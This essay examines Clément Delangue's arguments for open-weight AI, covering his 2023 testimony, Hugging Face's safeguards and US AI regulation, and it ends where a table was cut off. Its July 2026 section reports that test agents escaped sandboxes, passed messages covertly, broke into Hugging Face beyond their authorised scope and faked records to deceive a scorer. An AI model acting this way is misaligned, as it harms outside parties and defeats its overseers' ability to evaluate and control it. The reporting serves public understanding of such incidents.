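# Clément Delangue's case for open-source AI

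## The June 2023 testimony: openness as a source of safety

Clément Delangue is the co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, the main platform where developers share AI models. He is French and moved to the United States around 2013. He founded the company in New York in 2016 with Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, at first to build chatbots. It then turned to the Hub, a free platform for sharing models, datasets and software (Gorwa and Veale, 2023, *Moderating Model Marketplaces*). By July 2026 the Hub held over 2.9 million models, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026).

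A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. In the strict sense, an open-source model also comes with its code and information about its training data, though Delangue often calls open-weight models "open source" too. Outsiders can use a closed model only as a service from its developer or a partner, without access to the weights.

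Delangue argued before Congress on 22 June 2023 that open models make AI safer. He also argues that concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI and that fear-based stories about the technology lead to bad rules.

### What Delangue told the committee

Five witnesses appeared before the House Science Committee that day. Open models were already controversial in Washington. VentureBeat reported that two weeks earlier, senators had written to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak of Meta's language model LLaMA and its possible use for spam, fraud and malware.

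Delangue (2023), in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, argued that wider access to models and training data lets researchers and users understand AI systems, audit them and reduce their risks. He wrote that a few well-funded organisations dominated the field and gave outsiders little or no access to their newest systems. He acknowledged that a fully open system can attract malicious users, but warned that a fully closed one can hide illegal or harmful training data from auditors and democratic institutions. He called the course between them "ethical openness".

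Delangue wanted detailed documentation of every model and dataset, following well-defined protocols. He also wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, so that it could adapt its AI risk framework to widely used systems such as language models. He backed the National AI Research Resource, a planned public pool of computing power and data for researchers, and asked that it provide access to AI systems as well as hardware. None of these measures would have required a company to publish its models' weights.

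It is hard to dispute that more people studying a model will find more of its faults. But Delangue's case also requires that outsiders can study a model properly only if its weights are public, and that the good they do outweighs the harm malicious users do with the same files. He offered two pieces of evidence.

### Watermarks and the Stanford scores

The first was watermarking. Researchers at the University of Maryland had worked with OPT, a model whose weights Meta had released, to devise a way to hide a statistical mark in the text a language model writes. At each step, a language model computes a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. The Maryland method uses the preceding word to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" part and a "red" part, then adds a small bonus to the green scores. Readers don't notice the mark, but someone who knows the rule for the split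 can detect it by counting the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 words of ordinary text will contain about 100 green words. A text of that length with 140 almost certainly carries the mark, because 140 is more than five standard deviations above the expected count.

A researcher needs access to the scores to add that bonus, and a closed service that returns only finished text doesn't provide it. Open weights helped researchers build this safeguard, which supports Delangue's case. But the watermark works best on closed models, because whoever runs a model decides whether to apply it. The developer of a closed model can switch it on for every user, while a person running a downloaded copy of OPT can leave it out.

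His second piece of evidence was a week old. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, had graded ten developers against the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. They identified 22 requirements for makers of large general-purpose models, picked the 12 they could judge from public information, and awarded 0 to 4 points on each, for a maximum of 48. Delangue told Congress that only BigScience, the research project behind the open model BLOOM, had scored above 75%, while AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic had scored below 25%. (Hugging Face had a large part in BigScience, so he was citing his own side's work.) BLOOM's 36 points come to exactly 75%, and the Stanford team had written "at least". These are some of the scores that Tech Brew (2023) and Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023)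 reported:

| Model | Developer | Release | Points out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience | open | 36 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | closed | 27 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | closed | 25 |
| LLaMA | Meta | counted as open | 21 |
| Claude | Anthropic | closed | 7 |
| Luminous | Aleph Alpha | closed | 5 |

LLaMA's result is awkward for Delangue because its weights were in circulation, yet it finished behind two closed models. Under the *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance*, developers could earn 32 of the 48 points by publishing information or passing it on. Those points covered eight of the twelve criteria: data sources, copyrighted data, computing power, energy use, capabilities and limitations, risks and mitigations, the EU countries where the model is available, and documents for firms that build on it. The other four criteria (data governance, evaluations, testing and the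 labelling of machine-made content) assess both disclosure and conduct. Greenberg notes in *Are AI Models Ready to Comply with the EU AI Act?* that BLOOM's only zero was for the list of EU countries.

No criterion measures how much harm a model can do or how often it refuses dangerous requests. On risks and mitigations, a developer scores 4 out of 4 for listing the risks and countermeasures, reporting how well the countermeasures work, and explaining why the remaining risks cannot be removed, even if the countermeasures are weak. The draft law also required "appropriate levels" of safety and cybersecurity, but according to the project's *Methodology*, the team set that requirement aside as ill-defined until the Act was in place. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that their twelve criteria omitted some of the most substantive requirements.

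The study also found that open and closed developers had different strengths, but Delangue mentioned only the open developers' side. He said that EleutherAI, another open developer, did best on disclosure; it scored 19 of the 20 points for data and computing. He left out that closed developers did better on deployment, where PaLM 2 scored 11 of 12 points. Open developers did worse there because open release makes a model's later use hard to monitor or control.

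Delangue offered BLOOM's grade as an example of "safer AI thanks to openness" in his spoken statement, which is printed in the official record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The grade is good evidence that BigScience had told the public more about BLOOM than its rivals had about their models, but it doesn't show whether BLOOM was any safer. A high score also didn't depend on releasing weights, since a closed developer can publish documents as easily as an open one. The Stanford team thought many developers could reach the high 30s or the 40s through plausible changes to their practice.

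### The safeguards after a download

Delangue presented Congress with safeguards that Hugging Face already used. They work on the Hub or with people willing to follow rules, but they are much less effective once someone has copied a model's weights.

Model cards, which describe what a model is for and where it fails, are the mildest safeguard. The Hugging Face Hub had over 250,000 of them in 2023. A card can steer an honest user away from a bad application, but it can't stop anyone from misusing the model, and people can share the weights without it.

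Gating does more because people must identify themselves or accept terms before they download, which deters casual users and leaves a record of who took the file. But a single approved user can defeat it by sharing the file. Meta had offered LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied, and the weights still leaked.

Moderators can remove a model from the Hub, but they can't delete copies people have already downloaded, and users can upload those copies again. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users re-uploaded to the Hub about 5,000 image models that a rival site, Civitai, had banned. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face took down only some of the offending models whose addresses reporters sent it.

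Responsible AI licences (RAIL) are the one safeguard that still applies, at least in law, after someone downloads the weights. They forbid particular uses, such as predicting criminality or inferring sensitive facts about a person, and a user who breaks the terms loses the right to the model. Gorwa and Veale cite figures showing that the licences' share of the Hub's model repositories rose from 0.54% in late September 2022 to 9.81% four months later. But a licence is a contract, so someone has to discover the breach, find the person responsible and sue, and a fraudster running a model on a private machine leaves little evidence. Licences are most effective on the Hub, where staff may remove whatever violates one, though the results can be odd. In 2023, staff took down a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice because the licence of the underlying software prohibited political activity.

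### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face rushed out its gating feature in June 2022 in response to a single model. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had further trained GPT-J, an open language model, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, and run a bot there that posted over 30,000 times. He uploaded the weights to the Hub as GPT-4chan. Gorwa and Veale note that the company had no content policy that covered such a case.

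The argument took place on the model's page, in *Decision to Post*, a thread that KCramer had opened. A doctor and safety researcher proposed a registration system like those for sensitive medical data. Delangue called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but said the company had decided after a lot of internal debate to keep the model up, as long as it carried clear warnings and nobody could run it from the page. He gave the same reasons he would later give Congress: researchers could learn what such data does to a model, and GPT-4chan had already exposed a weakness in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by outscoring GPT-3 on it.

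Other users answered that people had already downloaded the weights more than a thousand times. Hugging Face then gated the model and, The Gradient reported, soon cut off access altogether. One user had put a copy on the Internet Archive and posted the link in the same thread. Outsiders had found and publicised the model's faults within days, as Delangue's argument predicts, but the removal came too late to contain the model.

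The Hub also hosts Spaces, applications that let visitors run a model in the browser. The company controls this service, so copying does not excuse misuse there. In June 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces across 14 generative tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their output, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. Seven of the nine leading image-editing models undressed a person in a test picture when plainly asked. The researchers then posted their own image-editing Spaces, which logged requests and returned only an error message. Of 1,081 requests in a week, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of those targeted a minor.

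Their code review could have missed filters applied outside a Space's own code, but this is unlikely because the company reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform was not technically possible. Senator Margaret Hassan asked Delangue to explain that statement in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). On this evidence, community moderation, one of the safeguards he had offered Congress in 2023, was weak even where no weights had left the Hub.

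### The other witnesses

Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, made the main case for caution. He recommended that the government require red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and other evaluation before anyone publishes or open-sources the largest models. He said that people were only beginning to learn how such models might help with cyberweapons, biological weapons or disinformation, and that after release "we're unable to take it back".

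Delangue answered Matheny's argument about safety with one about competition, saying that secrecy slows the United States more than it slows China. He neither accepted nor rejected the testing requirement.

Matheny and Delangue had disagreed more deeply earlier, when the chairman asked Matheny whether to regulate particular uses of AI or restrict the technology broadly. Matheny answered that for the largest models, nobody may know enough in advance to specify the uses. The chairman then asked Delangue how Congress could avoid stifling innovation, and Delangue favoured rules for particular sectors and applications, as with software. If Matheny is right, lawmakers will write rules about these models' uses after the weights have already spread.

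Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital, which had led Hugging Face's latest funding round, praised open models for letting customers keep their data private and giving start-ups something to build on. Rumman Chowdhury, then a fellow at Harvard, wanted outside researchers and auditors to have access to models and legal protection for probing them. She pointed out that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had agreed to give the British government access to their models. Dewey Murdick, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called for third-party auditing and for ways to request key model and training data for oversight. Chowdhury and Murdick wanted the scrutiny Delangue was asking for, but their proposals would also work on closed models.

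Representative Ted Lieu, who said he generally supported open source, asked how America could stay ahead if its rivals could copy everything. Delangue replied that open research had put the country ahead in the first place, and that the "T" in ChatGPT stands for the transformer, a design published in an open paper. Lieu's doubt, however, was about companies giving away their products, not about open research. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology record, the exchange moved on before Delangue could address it.

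### Release without recall, inspection without release

Matheny's objection has grown more pressing as models have become more capable. The developer of a closed model can fix a dangerous flaw for every user at once or withdraw the model, while the developer of an open one can publish a better version but cannot make anyone switch to it. People with the weights can also retrain a model to remove its guardrails, the training and filters that make it refuse certain requests. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined thousands of downloadable model variants to see how accessible deepfake tools had become. The developer's lack of control over a released model weakens the scrutiny argument, because outsiders find most faults in an open model after its release, when its developer can do least about them.

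Delangue has a partial answer. He conceded in his written testimony that open systems can attract malicious actors, but added that people can misuse any system, open or closed. In his spoken statement he listed staged releases among the technical safeguards. A developer who widens access gradually can catch some faults while the model can still be recalled. Kilcher went further in the GPT-4chan thread, challenging his critics to name a concrete harm that freely available models could not already cause. That is a fair test, and it probably favoured openness for many of the models on the Hub in 2023. But it does not justify releasing the first open model with a dangerous new ability, which is the case Matheny had in mind.

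The other objection is that auditors can inspect a model without its developer releasing it to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI, both closed developers, have since gone some way towards this by agreeing to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluate some of their models. Chowdhury had told the committee that in such inspections a company usually invited outside experts to look for flaws in private, then decided for itself what to tell the public.

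These arrangements allow scrutiny without public release, whereas Delangue's testimony relied on the two going together. They could also meet his own request that public research computing come with access to AI systems. The testimony comes closest to a reply when he complains that closed systems are often out of reach for researchers, auditors and democratic institutions. That complaint still partly holds, because the developer chooses who may look and on what terms. Such access would have been little use to the Maryland researchers, who picked their own question and tested their watermark on OPT without anyone having to appoint them as assessors.

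## The July 2026 attack: open models as a means of defence

Delangue's 2023 argument was about scrutiny: outsiders make models safer by studying them. An attack on his own company in July 2026 gave him a second argument, about defence. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. When the company tried to analyse the attack with closed models, their guardrails blocked the work, and it turned to an open-weight model from China. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line.)

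### How a test reached Hugging Face's servers

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task identifies a software flaw that the agent must use to break in and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no direct internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

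Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and worked from more than 70,000 messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Many of the tasks were impossible because the named flaw did not allow a break-in, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. All the sandboxes downloaded software from the same internal server. On the evening of 8 July, agents started leaving one another messages on that server, written into folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board.

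Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. Submitting those flags would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected a scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on fooling this check, which OpenAI had not set up, and some began searching Hugging Face for records of earlier runs that might show how the scoring worked.

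The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software server. On 10 July one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Early the next morning it uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's servers release internal data, and by the afternoon another agent was running commands on them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from a single server to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. About 700 agents took part. They copied four private code repositories and some internal credentials, but Hugging Face found that they had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test.

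Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI discovered its models' involvement on 20 July, when staff following up an alert about their own systems found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement the next day.

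### Days of attack, hours of analysis

The attack took days, although some press accounts say hours. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the summary of the company's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. This includes the time the agents spent preparing on other people's machines. They spent "roughly two and a half days" inside Hugging Face, according to a passage of the timeline quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Most of the activity fell on a single day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The investigation is what took hours. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face wrote that AI had let it do in hours an analysis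 that would usually take days.

Accounts also disagree about what the open model did. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face used it "to detect the attack and understand its scope". Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, went further, writing that the company said it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model.

The disclosure supports only the second half of Fortune's version. The intrusion was caught by Hugging Face's existing monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company did not name that model. Staff then used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events. It helped them decode the attackers' disguised commands, work out which credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

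Staff, not GLM-5.2, stopped the attack by closing the flaws, revoking credentials and rebuilding the affected machines. The attack had already lost most of its force by then, because a large share of the agents had stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but could not establish why.

The analysis had limits too. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the attackers had done, but on 16 July it did not know which model was behind the attack. It later concluded that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions. However, the METR investigators, who could read the agents' written reasoning, found that most had come mainly for information about the scorer. An open model can help a victim analyse its own logs, but OpenAI held the rest of the evidence.

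### Would vetted access have been enough?

On 2 August, Delangue described the lesson he took from the attack in CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026). He argued that guardrails could not distinguish defenders from attackers, that sensitive data had to stay on the company's own machines, and that a ban on Chinese models would weaken defenders.

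The point about guardrails is well supported. To analyse the attack, Hugging Face had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the hosted models' filters blocked it. METR's investigators ran into similar filters weeks later, when they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' transcripts. The same text can come from someone planning an attack or someone cleaning up after one, so a filter based only on the text will often be wrong.

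But the investigators' experience also suggests that defenders could get the help they need without open weights, if providers lifted filters for those they had vetted. OpenAI knew who the investigators were and turned the filters off for them, which they described as crucial to their work. OpenAI also runs a scheme for vetted defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, and added Hugging Face to it after the attack. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". On their own, the refusals show that defenders need to arrange access before an emergency.

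Vetted access lets the developer decide who can use a model, and the developer may have an interest in the outcome. Hugging Face did not name the models it tried first, but if one was OpenAI's, it was unknowingly asking for help from the company whose agents had attacked it. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that this model had misled them about the transcripts. A model from another closed developer would avoid this conflict, provided that developer had also approved the victim in time. A victim needs nobody's approval to use an open model that is already on its machines.

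Vetting is a weaker answer to the privacy argument, because data sent to a hosted model still goes to the provider even if the filter is lifted. These logs contained stolen credentials and details of the company's internal systems, all of which stayed in-house with GLM-5.2. But Hugging Face described keeping the data in-house as a "second benefit" and had tried hosted models first, so it must have been willing to send at least some attack data outside. A victim can also revoke stolen credentials, or remove them from the logs, before sharing anything. That works less well for customers' files and private code, which can't be revoked.

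Even so, privacy requires only that the model run on the defender's machines, not that its weights be public. A closed developer could license a model to a vetted company and install it there. Delangue's best reply is that few companies would get such a licence. In OpenAI's announcement he called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", and a small firm is unlikely to have been vetted before an attack begins. Such a firm may also lack the hardware to run a large open model. One reader raised this problem under Hugging Face's disclosure, and another answered that four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop machines, could run GLM-5.2 well enough for the job.

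Perrigo wrote, citing Axios, that the Trump administration was considering a ban on the top Chinese models. If the ban had covered GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would have lost the model it relied on most. The harm would have depended on whether another open model could have done the same work. The disclosure doesn't compare GLM-5.2 with other open models, though its timeline refers to open-weight "models" in the plural and singles out GLM-5.2.

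Delangue's conclusion is stronger given that a ban introduced now would take the model away from law-abiding security teams, while criminals would keep the copies they had already downloaded. An exemption for security work could fix that, but someone would again have to decide who counts as a defender.

### The same tools for attackers

Safety advocates draw a different lesson from the attack. Perrigo reported in late July that open models are widely seen as three to six months behind the closed models that carried out the attack. By that estimate, models with similar abilities would be available to download between late October 2026 and late January 2027. OpenAI's technical report advises companies to expect deliberate attacks by groups of agents in the near term that are more sophisticated than this one.

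OpenAI's next steps show the value of being able to withdraw a model. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family and locking away the weights, although staff found one more version still running six days later. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model itself. OpenAI could not have recalled those weights if they had been public, which was Matheny's objection in 2023.

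The objection needs qualifying, because model weights alone would not let a criminal repeat the attack. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, some for days, and gave some of them far more computation for reasoning than its customers can buy. An attacker with a downloaded model would still have to pay for computing power, though a smaller operation might be enough against a weaker target.

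Second, keeping the weights closed did not protect Hugging Face. The agents ran on a closed developer's own models, inside that developer's own test, with the filters off. In its disclosure, Hugging Face had considered whether the attackers had tricked a hosted model into misbehaving or were using an unrestricted open one, but neither was the case.

Whether open models help defenders more than attackers depends largely on what the models can do. Analysing an attack log is easier than finding an unknown flaw in a well-defended system, so a model less capable than the best closed ones may be able to do only the analysis. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the forensic work, and nothing in the investigations suggests that it could have carried out the attack. The July case is therefore good evidence for making models like GLM-5.2 available.

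It is much weaker evidence for releasing a model that can do both jobs. Such a model would also help defenders find flaws in their own systems, but they would have to fix those flaws and install the repairs before attackers found them. A delay between the best closed models and the best open ones gives defenders with vetted access to the closed models time to do that. Delangue's argument for broad access leaves out this head start.

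### Engineering mistakes and misbehaving models

Delangue has attributed the attack to engineering mistakes and complained that a documentary made the agents seem human. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, similarly blames OpenAI for neglecting "very basic engineering practices" and says that talk of autonomous machines helps the company avoid responsibility. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) also objects that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's dramatic retelling distracts from the culpability of the people at OpenAI.

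Much in OpenAI's technical report supports this reading. Agents had been using the software server as a message board since May, and around 26 May an internal team saw one do so and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the server this way, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents then overloaded the server on 4 July. Investigators found that the agents had gained administrator control of it, yet OpenAI restarted its hacking tests three days later. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

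Hugging Face made mistakes of its own. Its servers would run code hidden in an uploaded dataset, and the intruders moved through its systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

These failures explain how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them sooner, but not why they attacked another company. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that treated the attack as part of its task, and many agents wrote that it was out of bounds. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". Another acknowledged the same limit, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

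The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. According to its classifications, 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were seeking solutions or records of other runs, and 21 were trying to help other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of commands, which were small tests of a method for deceiving the scorer. A handful of agents considered alerting a human, but none did. A few showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it amounted to social engineering.

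Delangue's complaint about humanising the agents is partly fair. When one agent found the message board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Language models learn from human writing, so a line like that is poor evidence that the agent was excited. The investigators also warned that the AI tools they used to summarise the transcripts may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

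But the agents' actions are evidence of coordination, whatever their tone. They assigned one another work, signed some messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation, and ran experiments that helped the group at the risk of failing their own tasks. A film could wrongly give the agents feelings and still portray their actions accurately. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

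OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. Probing of off-limits systems also became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The misbehaviour therefore came partly from engineering mistakes, and Delangue's description can apply to it. Fixing the sandbox would have kept these agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have changed what they had learned to do when a task was impossible.

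OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the model with the instructions and software it uses in its products. Those protections are part of the service around the model, so someone who downloads an open model's weights gets whatever tendencies the model learned in training and has to supply the sandbox, instructions and monitoring.

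## The dispute over regulation: does fear serve the closed labs?

A developer's safeguards don't come with a model's weights, so lawmakers have a reason to control which weights get published. Delangue thinks fear will make them do it badly. Other defenders of open models go further and say the fear helps the closed labs that spread it, because it leads to rules only those labs can comply with. They are accusing the labs of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

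### From a warning to a withdrawn model

The argument is that closed labs warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, and alarmed lawmakers respond by requiring licences or by making developers liable for what others do with their models. A company with billions in revenue can pay for the lawyers, auditors and insurance. A developer that publishes weights can't see or stop what people do with their copies, however much it spends, so it stops publishing. Customers then have to buy from the closed labs.

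Delangue has made parts of this argument at different times. In June 2023 he told Congress that open-source AI was "extremely aligned with the American values and interests", as VentureBeat reported, and asked for rules on particular uses of AI. In the POLITICO Tech podcast episode *The Hugging Face case for open AI*, he defended open models as safe and as necessary to stop big technology companies from gaining more market power. In the July 2026 interview *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing*, he called competition, rather than consolidation, essential to the industry's future. That September he told the UN Security Council that fear-based narratives lead to poor decisions.

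These are claims about effects. Others have more plainly questioned the closed labs' motives, accusing them of exaggerating the danger to hobble their competitors. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), a report on Delangue's UN speech, accused the promoters of closed AI of invoking the threat of existential catastrophe to get open code banned, but those are the French outlet's words, not his.

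The two claims need different evidence, because a law prompted by a sincere warning can still entrench the biggest firms, and a warning can be true even when it benefits whoever gives it.

### Three minutes each in the Senate

On 13 September 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, gathered 22 executives, campaigners and researchers for a closed meeting on AI. Delangue wrote beforehand that the guest list might not be the most representative, and that he would try to speak about "openness, transparency, inclusiveness and distribution of power" (Seddiq, *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*).

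Each participant had three minutes to speak. A person in the room told Fortune (2023) that Elon Musk and former Google chief Eric Schmidt raised existential risks, while IBM's Arvind Krishna opposed the licensing that other companies favoured. Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed a licensing agency to another Senate panel in May, though he also said new rules should not hold back small companies and open-source projects. IBM's head of research wanted rules on the end use of AI, as Delangue had in June. Fortune (2023) observed in a second report that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests.

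The capture theory came up in December, at a later forum in the same series on catastrophic risks. Participants told Miller (2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*) that those present quickly rejected it. Their rejection is weak evidence against the theory, because they included an Anthropic co-founder and OpenAI's head of preparedness. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had called for a pause in training the largest models, noticed that the people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Financial interest could therefore bias people who dismiss the risk as well as those who warn of it.

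### What the company asked for

Hugging Face's written positions are more detailed than Delangue's speeches, but they are the company's rather than his own. In July 2023 the company joined GitHub, Creative Commons and three other organisations in a paper asking EU lawmakers to make two changes to the AI Act. They wanted it to make clear that sharing open-source components in a public repository would not by itself make a developer subject to the Act, and to set proportionate requirements for large models. The Act as adopted in 2024 exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

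In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on models with widely available weights. President Biden's executive order on AI had set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Hugging Face (2024) objected that no single variable, such as computing power, reliably shows what a model can do, and that any threshold will shift with time and incentives. It preferred to start with voluntary reporting of tests that others could repeat. It praised the EU's AI Office for its power to decide case by case which models pose a systemic risk, and wanted the United States to give NIST a similar role in setting standards.

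The company also wanted extra scrutiny, including cybersecurity audits, for models that need a lot of cloud computing because of their size or number of users. That may be sensible, but it would fall mainly on large hosted services, so Hugging Face's recommendations matched its own interests too.

In its comments, Hugging Face accepted that open weights can be riskier than a hosted service when the misuse requires retraining that the service doesn't allow, malicious content is easy to recognise, and the service's safeguards withstand basic attempts to evade them. This concession, which rarely appears in the public argument, implies that open models become relatively more dangerous as closed developers get better at guarding theirs. Hacking is a partial exception because malicious requests are hard to recognise there, as Hugging Face's own investigators found in July 2026.

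### Present harms first

Hugging Face's ethics researchers distrust talk of catastrophe for a separate reason. Margaret Mitchell, its chief ethics scientist, and three co-authors answered the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and passed over harms that AI companies were already causing, including worker exploitation, the taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. At a Senate forum that autumn, Mitchell wanted more discussion of data and consent, and she told Miller that she hoped for rules protecting individuals, since "corporations are good at protecting themselves".

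The company applied the same priorities in its NTIA comments. It ranked sexual images made without the subject's consent as the most serious and pressing risk of new models, based on novelty, scale, severity and how much difference openness makes. The models used to make these images fall far below any proposed computing threshold, and a group with moderate resources could train one from scratch. The company was less sure that openness mattered for cloned voices, since hosted services can do equal harm.

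There is a good case for this order of priorities because the victims are identifiable, the harm is measurable, and a legislature can act without settling what future models will do. But Hugging Face is an awkward advocate for it, given the deepfake models and "undressing" applications that researchers and reporters found on the Hub. Lawmakers also don't have to choose. A consent rule for images would do nothing about agents that break into other companies' servers, and such agents are no longer hypothetical, as they were in 2023.

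### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that came close to what the capture argument predicts. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training, it would have required developers to write a safety plan, secure the weights against theft and be able to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and, from 2026, required a yearly outside audit.

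The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so nobody would have had to recall downloaded weights. But the duty to take reasonable care extended to copies modified by other people, unless they had spent more than $10 million on retraining, which made them responsible themselves. Removing guardrails costs far less than that. A closed developer can largely prevent it, but an open developer would have had to plan for it. The argument about effects is sound here, because the same duty weighed more heavily on open releases.

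The companies' positions did not fit the argument about motives. OpenAI, the best-known closed lab, opposed the bill and said such rules should come from the federal government. Google also opposed it, as did Meta, the leading American publisher of open weights. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who owned a rival lab, said California should probably pass it. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the field who had no closed model to sell, also supported it.

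Anthropic fits the capture theory best, but one change it sought removed the state's power to penalise developers before harm occurred, which would have made the law easier on open developers too. OpenAI's opposition is harder to reconcile with the theory. A company may oppose one bill because it hopes to have more influence over another, and Altman had asked for a federal agency. Still, the theory is hard to test if both support and opposition count as evidence of capture.

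Meta was also both a large firm and an open developer, so the dispute did not simply set one group against the other. LeCun (2023) had told senators in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* that it was better to develop AI openly than "behind closed doors by a handful of companies", though he added that not every model should be open. Meta could have afforded the audits. The small companies that build on its weights were more likely to suffer, because they would have had no duties under the bill but could have lost their supply of new models. The risk was not immediate, since Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train by the company's own account, well under half the threshold.

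Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. Hugging Face had made much the same criticism of thresholds to the NTIA that spring. But the threshold would also have exempted small developers. Critics of a size test therefore need another way to exempt university laboratories and start-ups, and a capability test is the obvious alternative.

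### The laws that passed

California adopted a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. New York's legislators later amended their law to bring it closer to California's.

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
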